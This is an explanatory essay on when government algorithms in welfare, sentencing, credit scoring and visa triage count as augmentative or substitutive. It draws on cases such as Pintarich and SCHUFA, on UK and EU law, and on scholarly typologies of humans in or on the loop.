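# Classifying government algorithms as augmentative or substitutive, and who must prove the classification

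## What the two labels mean and what depends on them

Governments use algorithms in fields such as criminal justice, education and the payment of benefits. An augmentative algorithm informs an official, whose own judgment still decides the case. A substitutive algorithm determines the decision, whether or not an official signs it. Public bodies usually prefer to call their algorithms augmentative, and outsiders often find this claim hard to check.

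Suppose a welfare agency uses a model that flags 6,000 claims a month for suspension, and five officials confirm or lift each payment suspension. The agency calls the model "decision support", which is right on paper because a person deals with every flag. Each official handles 1,200 flags a month on average, or about 60 per working day, and a claimant cannot tell from the label what an official does with the sixtieth flag of the day.

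British employers have described their recruitment software in much the same way. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found evidence that these tools often made decisions without meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

### The terms

An algorithm is a set of instructions for completing a task or solving a problem, which is roughly the definition in the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What is ADM?* (2026). This covers both a machine-learning model, which finds patterns in past cases, and a formula in a spreadsheet. Such breadth causes disagreement about which systems count. New York City set up a task force on automated decision systems in 2018, and its members spent months failing to agree on what they were studying, including whether to count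 an Excel spreadsheet. In *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021) use this example to show that definitions determine which systems are regulated.

An official is a person who holds a public post and acts with the agency's authority. Discretion is the room the law leaves an official to choose between outcomes or to judge whether a loosely worded condition holds. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, software that rejects applicants under 18, where a regulation plainly sets that age, replaces no judgment and falls outside the directive, but software that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial falls within it. The two labels matter little where a rule leaves no judgment to augment or replace.

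The output is whatever the algorithm gives the official, such as a score, flag, ranking, summary, draft or recommendation. A decision point is a step in a procedure at which a person's treatment can change. The welfare agency has at least two: the flag, which exposes a claim to suspension, and the official's choice to confirm or lift. (Finer scales of human and machine roles exist, with more than two steps.)

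### Four grounds for choosing a label

The formal ground is who has the power to decide under statutes, internal rules and delegations (the documents that pass powers down to staff). These may give the five officials the power to suspend a payment, or they may let the flag take effect by itself.

The informational ground is whether the official has relevant information beyond the output and can use it. For the five officials, this depends on whether they can open the claimant's file and read an explanation, or see only the flag.

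The procedural ground is whether the official has the time and authority to depart from the algorithm's output, and whether working rules allow it. With 1,200 flags a month, this depends on whether an official can stop to investigate one and lift the suspension without a supervisor's permission.

Records and tests can provide empirical grounds for the classification by showing what officials do with the algorithm's output. For the 6,000 suspensions, they would show how many the five officials lift and whether those are the ones the model got wrong.

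Discussing the empirical ground requires four more terms. An override is an official's decision that departs from the output, so each lifted suspension is an override. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the official's decision matches the output; at 100%, the officials would confirm all 6,000 suspensions. Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without independent assessment. A high agreement rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because the flags might be correct. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists have long worried about this tendency, and *Decision-makers' Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) examines it in public organisations.

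### What turns on the label

Statutes commonly give a power to a person or an office. If a welfare statute lets an officer suspend a payment if the officer is satisfied that the claimant has broken a condition, a suspension that no officer has considered may be unlawful.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows how much can depend on this. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to waive the interest. A tax officer entered details into a template, and the software produced a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, which, according to the letter, included interest. The officer did not read the letter before it was sent. Pintarich relied on it to borrow from a bank and paid on time, but the tax office later agreed to waive only a small part of the interest.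 Two of the three judges held that the letter did not prevent this, because a decision to waive required both a conclusion on the application and an outward act, and nobody had reached a conclusion. The High Court refused leave for a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018).

The majority's reasoning applies well to the welfare agency. An official who clicks "confirm" 60 times a day performs the outward act each time but may not reach a conclusion, and calling the system "decision support" assumes that they do reach one. However, a template letter is very different from a predictive model, and the majority called the circumstances "quite unusual" and accepted that their account of a decision might not suit every legal issue.

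Justice Kerr, dissenting, argued that the legal idea of a decision must change as machines take over more of the work, and noted that some Australian statutes already treat a computer program's decision as the agency's own. Under such a statute, a substitutive system can lawfully exercise the agency's power.

Rights against automated decisions can also depend on the label. In the UK, under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision is based on personal data and has a legal or similarly significant effect, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the five officials' involvement is meaningful, the welfare claimants do not get these rights. They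 may well have others, since decisions outside these provisions often still carry duties of review and transparency, according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review by LOTI and Shoosmiths.

The same Act sets a different threshold for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The welfare officials plainly have that opportunity. But the general provision depends on whether they use it in a way that makes their involvement meaningful, which is harder to determine.

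In Canada, much less depends on the label. The federal directive covers both systems that make an administrative decision and systems that only support one, even when an officer makes the final decision. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by calling its model "decision support".

The label also affects whose reasons a court reviews, because courts generally look to the reasons of whoever made the decision. If an official decides, a claimant can argue that the official overlooked a payslip, say, or misread the income rule. If the model decides, the official's note explains very little, and the reasons worth reviewing are in the data the model uses, the score at which it flags a claim, and the agency's choice to rely on it. The judges in *Pintarich* could examine the tax officer's testimony and a case note. To review a model's flag, judges would need somebody to explain how the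 model works.

The label also affects who answers for errors. When a system at Stanford Medical Center put senior administrators ahead of frontline workers for Covid-19 vaccines, staff blamed a "very complex algorithm", but Levy and colleagues observe that the algorithm had followed the rules people gave it. An agency can also deflect blame from managers onto the staff who use an algorithm. After a run of wrongful suspensions, the welfare agency could point to the five officials who confirmed them. That would draw attention away from the managers who bought the model and set its threshold, who have the most to explain if the system is really substitutive.

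### What counts as a human decision

One response is to demand a right to have a human decide. The legal scholar Aziz Huq begins *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) by observing that no jurisdiction had precisely defined what this right entails. The most important version was Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing".

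Huq argues that, taken literally, those words describe nothing that exists. Engineers choose a model's architecture, and other people select its training data, which records earlier human conduct. Still others keep the system running. Because every machine decision involves people, every agency would already honour a right to some human element, and the welfare agency could satisfy it by naming the contractor who built the model.

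Huq resolves this problem by timing, arguing that the right has content only if it requires human judgment after the machine has classified the particular person. That excludes the contractor but not the five officials, who become involved after the classification.

The GDPR does not define "meaningful" review, and Huq leaves open whether it means reconsidering the case on its merits or checking that the procedure and the technology worked properly. If an official verifies that the flag belongs to the right claimant and that the system logged no fault, then clicks "confirm", a human has reviewed the case after the classification. But the official has not judged whether the payment should stop, so the model is still substitutive.

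The Wisconsin Supreme Court drew a different line in *State v. Loomis* (2016), which Huq discusses. It allowed a risk score in sentencing but held that the score could not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender could safely remain under supervision in the community. This line is closer to the distinction between the two labels, but it is difficult to enforce because a score can determine an outcome without the judge saying so, or perhaps even noticing.

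### Burdens and presumptions

If a claimant and the agency disagree about the label and the records contain little evidence, the result may depend on which of them had to prove the classification. The rules about proof are easier to see in an ordinary dispute about a letter.

Suppose a landlord who wants to evict a tenant has to show that the tenant received notice. The landlord bears the burden of production, which is the duty to put forward evidence on a point. Without any evidence of notice, the case fails before the tenant has to answer. The landlord brings a copy of the letter and proof of postage. Many courts will then presume that a correctly addressed and posted letter arrived. A presumption is a conclusion that stands until someone rebuts it with evidence. The tenant replies with evidence that the building's post went missing that week. Legal systems differ on how much force the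 presumption keeps after that. If it drops away and the judge cannot tell whether the letter arrived, the landlord loses, because the landlord also bears the burden of persuasion, which is the risk of losing on a point if the evidence leaves it undecided.

In the welfare case, the dispute is over whether the officials form their own judgment on the flags. The majority in *Pintarich* remarked that anyone who wants to show that a letter communicating a decision did not reflect a conclusion would usually need evidence. That remark works rather like a presumption here. The tax office had such evidence because its own officer testified. A welfare claimant has no such witness, and the agency holds most of the logs and case notes, which is one reason people argue over who should carry the burden of proof.

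### A label is not a verdict on the system

A substitutive system can be accurate and lawful. UK law permits many solely automated decisions with significant effects if the safeguards are in place, with tighter limits for sensitive data. Huq finds no general justification for a right to a human decision and suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, such a decision does not rely on flawed training data and meets ordinary industry standards.

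One of Huq's examples is Flint, Michigan, which used a highly effective machine-learning tool to find defective water pipes. In 2018, under community pressure, the city dropped the tool and went back to human choices, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The example is stronger on accuracy than on fair treatment, because a welfare claimant, unlike a pipe, may have a good explanation to offer. Huq also retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after failing an automated background check. The error surfaced only when one conscientious person looked into the result.

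Even real human judgment has its own risks. Besides automation bias, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc raise the concern that decision-makers may follow algorithmic advice selectively, when it matches what they already believe about a group of people. Suppose the five welfare officials studied every flag carefully but mostly lifted the suspensions of claimants they were inclined to trust. The agency would be right to call its model decision support, but the claimants the officials distrusted would still have good reason to complain.

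## Typologies of human and machine roles in public decisions

Lawyers, computer scientists and scholars of public administration have built typologies of the roles people and machines play when an agency uses an algorithm. Straub, Morgan and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in government*, found that scholars often don't acknowledge, let alone build on, each other's typologies. Whether a welfare agency labels its algorithm augmentative or substitutive therefore depends partly on which typology its lawyers happen to use.

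Two facts about the agency matter most in what follows. The first is whether a payment stops as soon as the model flags the claim or only once an official confirms the flag. The second is whether the official studies the claim or clicks "confirm" without reading it.

### Two, three or five classes

McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, distinguishes algorithms that are a decision-maker's tool from those that are new decision-makers. In Canadian law, which McCann writes about, discretion means reasoning about the particular person with attention to the factors the legislature cares about. McCann argues that variation in an algorithm's outputs, even random variation, is not discretion, because the designers fixed its limits in advance. Where a statute calls for discretion, the people around the algorithm have to supply it. On this view, Vancouver could let an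 algorithm issue dog licences, which require only some information and a payment, but not decide which dogs are aggressive enough to need a muzzle.

McCann imagines an animal shelter where an algorithm recommends approving or rejecting each adoption. An employee checks whatever the algorithm highlighted, looks over the rest of the form for reasons to disagree, finds none and follows the recommendation. McCann still considers the algorithm a tool. The welfare model would also be a tool if the officials reviewed claims in the same way. But McCann warns that staff may stop forming opinions if an agency demands a pace they can't reach without the algorithm. Whether 60 flags a day is such a pace depends on how long a claim takes to read.

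*The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (2025) uses a similar pair of classes but sorts cases differently. It separates government "through" algorithms, where people keep the main role and supervise a tool, from government "by" algorithms, where much of the deciding shifts to the system. It places people who review recommendations instead of working out solutions under "by", which would cover the welfare officials and probably McCann's shelter employee. Yet it counts automated tax processing as "through" because the system applies predefined rules. This scheme puts more weight on who controls the rules than the previous one, which emphasizes who judges the case.

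Adding a middle category avoids this clash. *Automated Decision-making and Good Administration* (Røhl, 2023) describes a continuum from systems that present data, through systems that suggest a decision, to systems that decide without an official. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) proposes human, automated and hybrid decisions, and combines these with the older legal division between binding acts, where the law dictates the result, and discretionary ones. A speed-camera fine is automated and binding. A benefit that an official grants after seeing an AI-generated score is hybrid, and so is the welfare agency's suspension if it waits for a human decision. The drawback is that the suspension counts as hybrid whether or not the official studies the claim.

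Ferrari Zumbini wants special rules for the hybrid class. An official who departs from a score should explain why, while one who agrees need only cite the algorithm's criteria. This seems risky for the welfare agency, because it makes confirming a flag less work than lifting a suspension. National law can also encourage agencies to classify systems as hybrid on paper. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 allows public authorities to use AI only to support a human decision-maker, so an Italian agency has a strong incentive to describe its system that way.

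Sætra's five-class typology of political AI systems doesn't solve the problem either. It covers AI that supports, assists, alleviates, augments or supplants decision-makers, and Straub and colleagues criticise it for leaving out bias and fairness. Going by the everyday meaning of the verbs, the welfare agency could defend any of the first four classes. It could say that its model "alleviates" a workload and "assists" officials whether or not anyone reads the file.

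Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, object to role-based classes for another reason: a system that "suggests" may produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of text. They sort systems by technology, into hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. This helps with the informational ground, since an official can check a hand-coded income rule against a payslip but can do little with an unexplained score. It doesn't show who makes the decision, because careful and careless officials could use the same black-box model. Rystrøm and colleagues accept that technical detail should complement the study of organisations, not replace it.

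### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, first distinguish human roles by cause and effect. They take a decision process, such as suspending a payment, and imagine that the human does nothing. If no decision can then take effect, the human is "in the loop" and works as a gate. If a decision takes effect anyway, but the human could have stopped or changed it, the human is "on the loop" and works as a switch.

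A person is in the loop of a process if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process always produces an effective decision when nobody outside it intervenes, but the person's intervention could, in at least one possible case, prevent, modify or override that decision or the process itself.

If a flagged claimant's welfare payments continue until an official clicks "confirm", the officials are gates. They are switches if the flag stops the payment and they can only restore it, or if the payment stops after a week unless somebody objects. An influential scale of automation levels puts approval and veto just one level apart, but Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between them. If all five officials fell ill, every flagged claimant would still be paid if the officials were gates but would lose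 the money if they were switches.

To change a decision, a switch also has to work before that decision takes effect. A manager who reads the logs at the end of the month and raises the model's threshold is on the loop in a weaker sense, because the change affects only later flags.

Under this taxonomy, a mandatory sign-off is a gate however routine it becomes, so an official who clicks "confirm" 60 times a day without reading is in the loop. Baum and Laux accept this and treat the quality of oversight separately. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system and intervene to substantially reduce the risks it creates, so the careless official does not qualify. They argue that a well-prepared person at a switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate.

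Gates and switches therefore don't line up with the two labels. A model behind an unread sign-off is substitutive even though nothing happens without the official. Where the flag itself stops the payment, the model is substitutive for the first suspension, but it may be augmentative for the later decision to restore the money, if an official really studies the claim. (Which of these decisions to classify is a question in its own right.)

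Baum and Laux add a second dimension, how the human thinks. In a "complementary" arrangement, the person could in principle reach the same judgment by independent means, as a welfare official could with the payslips and the income rule. In a "hybrid" one, the judgment depends on the machine's way of representing the case, as when a surgeon sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality display. (Ferrari Zumbini uses "hybrid" for something much broader.) One of their intermediate cases is an analyst whose intuitions have formed over long exposure to a predictive model. After some years of reading flagged claims, the five officials might become suspicious of whatever the model would flag. They would still judge each claim, but their judgment would be a poor check on the model.

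### The human as an oracle

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) models human involvement using oracle machines, a concept from computability theory. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a query to an outside source and continue with the answer. The paper treats the human as that source and classifies set-ups by how many of the machine's queries matter.

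A question is a "real query" if different answers can send the computation down branches that don't all have the same possible outputs. The human may also halt the machine, but a halt without output doesn't make a query real. Their everyday example is a route planner. In what they call trivial monitoring, the planner offers the driver one route to accept or reject. In endpoint action, it offers several routes to choose from. In involved interaction, it works with the driver throughout, from where and when to travel to how many stops to make.

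Formally, let the human be a function *f* that turns a question into an answer, and let *x* be the case. The machine and the human together compute a result *g*(*x*).

- In trivial monitoring, *g*(*x*) = *t*(*x*), where *t* is a total function (one that gives an output for every input) and doesn't depend on *f*. The human can only stop the machine before it finishes.
- In an endpoint action, the machine works out a question *h*(*x*), asks it, and outputs the answer, so *g*(*x*) = *f*(*h*(*x*)). This is a many-one reduction of *g* to *f*.
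- In an involved interaction, the machine asks *q*₁ = *h*₁(*x*), receives *a*₁ = *f*(*q*₁), uses that answer to form *q*₂ = *h*₂(*x*, *a*₁), and so on, possibly without any limit set in advance. This is a Turing reduction but not a many-one reduction.

The welfare agency fits two of these descriptions. If lifting a suspension only cancels the model's proposal, the officials are trivially monitoring, like the driver with one route. If lifting it counts as deciding that the payment continues, the click is a real query and the set-up is an endpoint action. The same software could fit either description. The second seems better for benefits, since a claimant who keeps the money has received an outcome, but the mathematics doesn't determine which is right.

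The two formal schemes also differ on this point. Chiodo and colleagues associate trivial monitoring, including by a gatekeeper who signs off at the end, with being *on* the loop, whereas Baum and Laux consider an official whose signature the process requires to be *in* the loop. The meaning of "human in the loop" in an agency's documents therefore depends on whose definition the agency is using.

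Neither scheme detects rubber-stamping by itself. A query counts as real because different answers would lead to different results, even if the official always gives the same answer. If *f* returns "confirm" on every claim, the official is still formally performing an endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues recognise that practice can fall short of design, and discuss SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, as a case where an endpoint action had reverted to trivial monitoring.

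One argument for more real queries is that each one shows people something about what the machine is doing. However, a long exchange makes it harder to say whose contribution caused a bad result. Counting queries can also mislead. A planner could ask a driver 20 yes-or-no questions, or one question at the end with 2²⁰ routes to choose from, more than a million. The second design requires an endpoint action that no human could perform.

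### Apparent and actual involvement

A claimant can't see from outside what roles the human and the machine played in a decision. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes whether a human is in the loop from whether one appears to be. Its definition counts a human as in the loop if a machine first sorts the cases and the human then has some meaningful influence over what happens in particular ones, which excludes people who only write the software.

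| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be in the loop** | Manifest humanity: a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of imaging technology | Skeuomorphic humanity: a chatbot seems to be a person |
| **No human appears to be in the loop** | Faux automation: a remote driver steers a robot that seems to drive itself | Full automation: a lottery picks winners with no human judgment |

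("Skeuomorphic" describes a design that imitates an older one, here a human official.)

Suppose the welfare agency's letters carry an official's name. The agency belongs in the top left of the table if the official studied the claim, and in the top right if the official clicked "confirm" without reading it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that this mismatch between appearance and reality can deprive people of a meaningful chance to contest a decision, and that it also harms public debate. Voters can hardly discuss whether they want a computer to suspend benefits if they believe that people are doing it.

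The agency could fix the mismatch by giving officials enough time to judge each claim, or by admitting that the model's output determines the outcome. The second option is cheaper and requires no change to the software, but it might subject the agency to legal duties it had hoped to avoid.

### Discretion that moves to the designers

All these schemes look mainly at the point where a case meets an official. In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) look at the whole organisation, restating an account that two of them first gave in 2002. In a "street-level" bureaucracy, officials dealt with applicants in person and had wide discretion, which they could use unfairly. Dutch officials, for example, gave women students smaller grants because women could supposedly sew their own clothes. In a "screen-level" bureaucracy, officials mostly entered forms into a system and checked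 the decisions it produced. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, software handles most cases from start to finish, and discretion has moved to the people who turn the law into code.

In the Netherlands, a computer made 77% of child benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens submitted each year. Officials handled the remaining returns, but fixed fraud-risk rules selected them. The move to designers may be less complete than it appears from these figures, because Zouridis and colleagues also cite research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that front-line staff kept some freedom of choice and that automation had hidden it.

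The five welfare officials look like screen-level staff. Whoever set the score at which the model flags a claim had more influence than any of them, because that threshold exposes 6,000 claims a month to suspension and keeps the rest off the officials' screens. That person exercised discretion, but not over any particular claimant, so that discretion can't make the model augmentative. An agency can therefore have plenty of human discretion and still run a substitutive system.

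### Where the two labels and four grounds come from

"Augmentative" and "substitutive" are working terms that no published typology seems to define for public decisions. The nearest match in wording is *Complementarity, Augmentation, or Substitutivity?* (2025), which concerns the effect of generative AI on the US federal workforce. A model can take over decisions without replacing any staff, since the welfare agency could keep all five officials on its payroll while its model settled every claim.

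The four grounds are also a working framework, though parts of it resemble existing proposals. Baum and Laux say that human involvement is meaningful only if the person has capacities, information and authority, as well as the right causal position. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) sets three conditions for replacing a human reviewer with software. The system must have access to the information that the policy requires, or be able to ask for it or abstain. Its outputs must meet the review's quality standards on the cases it will handle. And a valid mandate must permit it to act. These conditions apply to a planned replacement, whereas the four grounds help show whether an unannounced replacement has already happened.

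A claimant's lawyer therefore can't cite the four grounds to a court as an accepted test. The lawyer would have to argue from the relevant statute and use the grounds to organise the evidence.

### What a two-way label gains and loses

Many finer schemes are available, and the case for using only two classes is mostly legal. A right to contest a decision either applies or doesn't. The UK's test of "no meaningful human involvement" is binary in this way, and a statute with five classes would still have to specify which of them trigger the right. It is also harder for an agency to be evasive with only two labels than when it can choose one like "hybrid" or "alleviate".

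Classifying systems as either augmentative or substitutive hides differences of degree. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) examines automated systems in migration and asylum, where many tools assist officials without replacing them. Palmiotto argues that current legal categories fail to capture this variety, and proposes a taxonomy for working out which fundamental rights are at stake. An agency that knows where the line falls may also do just enough to get the classification it prefers.

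The degree of human involvement can vary within a single office. If two of the five welfare officials open every file and the other three never open any, about 2,400 claims a month get a human judgment and 3,600 don't. The system is then augmentative for some claims and substitutive for others, so neither label fits all of them. "Hybrid" covers the mix, but it doesn't tell a claimant which official had the file.

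## Finding the decision that is being classified

One algorithm can contribute to several decisions about the same person, so the labels "augmentative" and "substitutive" have to apply to each decision rather than to the software. Otherwise, an agency can classify the software by whichever decision sounds best. The welfare agency could say that an official makes the final decision on every suspension, without mentioning that the payments may have stopped three weeks before the official reviewed the case.

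Baum and Laux illustrate this with a self-driving car. The car might wait for the driver to confirm each lane change, choose its own route unless the driver objects, and brake in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in. We can't say whether the car has a human in the loop without specifying which process we mean. The same is true of a benefits system, but its processes are harder to tell apart because they share a screen and a case number.

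### Mapping the decision points

The first job is therefore to map every step from intake to appeal, recording what the algorithm outputs at each step and what happens to the claimant if no official does anything further. The welfare agency's map below assumes that a flag stops the payment at once.

| Step | What the model outputs | What happens if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant reports their income | Nothing | Payment continues |
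| The model scores the claim | A score | Payment continues |
| The score passes the threshold | A flag | Payment stops |
| An official reviews the flag | Nothing new | Payment stays stopped |
| The claimant appeals | Nothing new, but the flag is in the file | The suspension stands |

So the model is substitutive at the third step but may be augmentative at the fourth. The five officials clear about 300 flags per working day in total, so if the model runs once a month, the last of the 6,000 claimants waits about 20 working days between these steps for a human to look at the case. If that claimant misses a rent payment while waiting, restoring the benefit doesn't undo it.

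If payments continued until an official confirmed the flag, the third row would read "Payment continues".

The map should also include delays. In *Algorithms, Administrative Law and Administrative Justice*, Daly discusses a *Guardian* report that about 20 British councils had stopped using an algorithm that flagged benefit claims as high risk. A flag only led staff to double-check the claim, but that could delay payment without the claimant knowing why. One council found that the tool often marked low-risk claims as high-risk. Daly also offers a more positive reading, that the algorithm cleared many claimants whom an officer might otherwise have investigated.

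### When a score is already a decision

Asking what happens if nobody intervenes isn't always enough to identify the decision. Suppose a bank employee reads an applicant's credit score and refuses a loan. Without the employee there would be no refusal, so the employee seems to be deciding. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the *SCHUFA* case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) looked at the earlier step of producing the score.

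SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company, groups people with others who have similar characteristics to predict whether they will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose its data on her and delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it cited trade secrecy in refusing to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

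That court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The Court based its finding on the third condition on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. It concluded that producing the score was itself an automated decision because the score played a "determining role" in the granting of credit.

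A human at the bank may well have signed the refusal, but that came after the decision the Court was examining.

The Court's main practical reason was a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, because it would not have decided anything. The bank couldn't explain it either, because it generally doesn't have that information. Treating the score only as a preparatory step could therefore let companies circumvent Article 22. On the Court's reading, Article 22 prohibits this kind of scoring unless a contract makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and provides safeguards.

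The judges in Wiesbaden seriously doubted that the German statute on scoring was such a law, and the Court left them to check. The Court also did not say how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. Refusal in almost all cases is enough, but the judgment gives no percentage, and the finding concerned only low scores. A bank might refuse nearly everyone with a low score and still carefully assess applicants with a good one.

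It is also unclear how far the ruling applies within a single organisation. The Court stressed that three parties were involved, whereas the welfare agency runs its own model and could explain it, so the argument about missing information is weaker there. But the argument about effect is no weaker, because if the five officials confirm nearly every flag, a claimant in the EU could reasonably argue that the flag is already the decision, even where payments continue until an official confirms it.

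*SCHUFA* was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and the text it interpreted was still in force in December 2026. The European Commission proposed changing that text in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council, which represents the member states, seems to have dropped the idea early. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed its apparent removal, and the list of main GDPR changes in a June note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), doesn't mention Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks can't start until the European Parliament has its own position, according to Rijo's *EU Council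 agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected Parliament to have one in February.

### Sorting visa applications

Canada's immigration department uses a model to triage applications for visitor visas from abroad. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) analyses the department's published impact assessment and a peer review of the model. The model is a decision tree, which applies a series of branching tests to each case. It puts applications into tiers by complexity and can find some applicants eligible by itself, but only officers can refuse an application. An officer then checks every eligible applicant for admissibility, a separate requirement, and can reconsider eligibility if something relevant comes up. Officers make the final decision on each application.

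The department can truthfully say that officers decide every application, but the role of automation varies between steps. Triage comes first and involves no human judgment about the particular file. The model is then substitutive on eligibility for the applicants it finds eligible, because that finding stands unless an officer changes it. Officers judge the eligibility of everyone else themselves, and they decide admissibility for every applicant.

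Officers see neither the triage rules nor the model's analysis of a file. This is meant to protect their judgment, since they can't defer to a rating they can't see. The protection may be incomplete, because an officer who has to assess eligibility could guess that the model didn't clear the applicant, and might start out suspicious. The published assessment doesn't show whether this happens.

For the applicant, the most likely effect of triage is a shorter or longer wait. The department rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", pointing out that it automates only positive findings. Das and colleagues contrast this rating with Reddit posts in which applicants connected delays and refusals to job offers, weddings and a baby due in November. Those posts can't show that the model lengthened anyone's wait, because the applicants didn't know how it had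 sorted them. The assessment also gives little information about how routing affects processing, so an outsider would have to leave that cell of the map blank.

Daly describes a British tool that rated each visa application red, amber or green according to how much scrutiny it needed. A caseworker still made the decision, but was supposed to spend more time on a red application and had to justify approving one to a more senior officer. About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones. These figures alone don't show how much the rating affected decisions, since weaker applications might have failed anyway.

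The stronger evidence against the tool was a feedback loop. The tool rated applicants partly by nationality, and it counted earlier refusals against that nationality. More red ratings led to more refusals, which led to more red ratings. Critics argued that this was discriminatory and irrational, and the government withdrew the tool in the summer of 2020.

Nothing happened to a red application unless someone acted on it, so a map that records only defaults makes the caseworker look like the decision-maker. A good map must also record that the red rating made approval harder.

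According to Daly, Canada labelled applications by complexity and Britain by likelihood of success, so the Canadian labels gave officers no obvious reason to look for grounds to refuse. This may overstate the difference. The Canadian peer review discussed the problem that refusals made up a small share of the cases used to build the model, which suggests that the model also learned from past approvals and refusals. If so, the more important difference is that British caseworkers saw the rating and Canadian officers don't.

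### Ranking people when there isn't enough to go round

A ranking can settle outcomes without anyone refusing a person anything. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, model an agency that has *B* units of something, such as homes, and more than *B* people who need one. It puts people into ranked categories and serves the categories in order. Let *A* be the number of people ranked above a category and *n* the number in it. Each person in that category then has this chance of getting a unit:

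- 1, if *A* + *n* ≤ *B*
- (*B* − *A*)/*n*, if *A* < *B* < *A* + *n*
- 0, if *A* ≥ *B*

If 100 homes are allocated by rank to people in three categories of 60, 80 and 200, everyone in the top category gets a home, half of those in the middle category do, and nobody in the bottom category does. An official may carefully interview each of the first 100 people, but the ranking has already determined the outcome for the 200 at the bottom.

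Moon and Guha compare this with a weighted scheme, which reserves a share of the homes for each category. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the chances of getting a home become about 83%, 37.5% and 10%. The same scores then determine much less of the outcome, so the map should record both the ranking and the rule that turns it into an allocation. The model is deliberately simple, and the effect would be weaker if staff could take cases out of order.

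Officials' time can be scarce in the same way. The five welfare officials review all 6,000 flags each month, so the order of the queue affects only how long people wait. If one official left and the others kept their usual pace, they would clear 4,800 flags a month, and 1,200 claimants would remain suspended with no review. Whatever ordered the queue would have decided those claimants' cases for that month, even though neither the model nor the suspension rules had changed.

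### Software that limits the reasons

Software can shape a decision without recommending an outcome. In the United States, examiners who make the initial decision on a disability claim must use the Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes how eCAT leads examiners through the five steps that the regulations require, using a series of screens and compulsory fields. eCAT then generates a standard explanation, which becomes part of the record that judges review.

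The examiner chooses the result, but the software sets the order of the evidence and the options available at each stage. If the screens don't let the examiner enter a lawful line of reasoning, it won't appear in the explanation. A judge reading the record can't tell whether the examiner rejected that reasoning or had no way to enter it.

Talbert's main example is a change in version 9.0, when the agency set up eCAT so that examiners could no longer inadvertently use a particular vocational rule to direct a determination. The agency changed the software but not the regulation. The example shows that a setting can control reasoning in every case, but it doesn't show that claimants lost anything. If examiners had been using the rule by mistake, the change may simply have stopped an error.

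Talbert accepts that a stronger case is US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's removal of the "release" recommendation from its risk assessment software, which one study estimated halved releases. The agency took away an outcome, whereas eCAT restricts some of the routes to an outcome.

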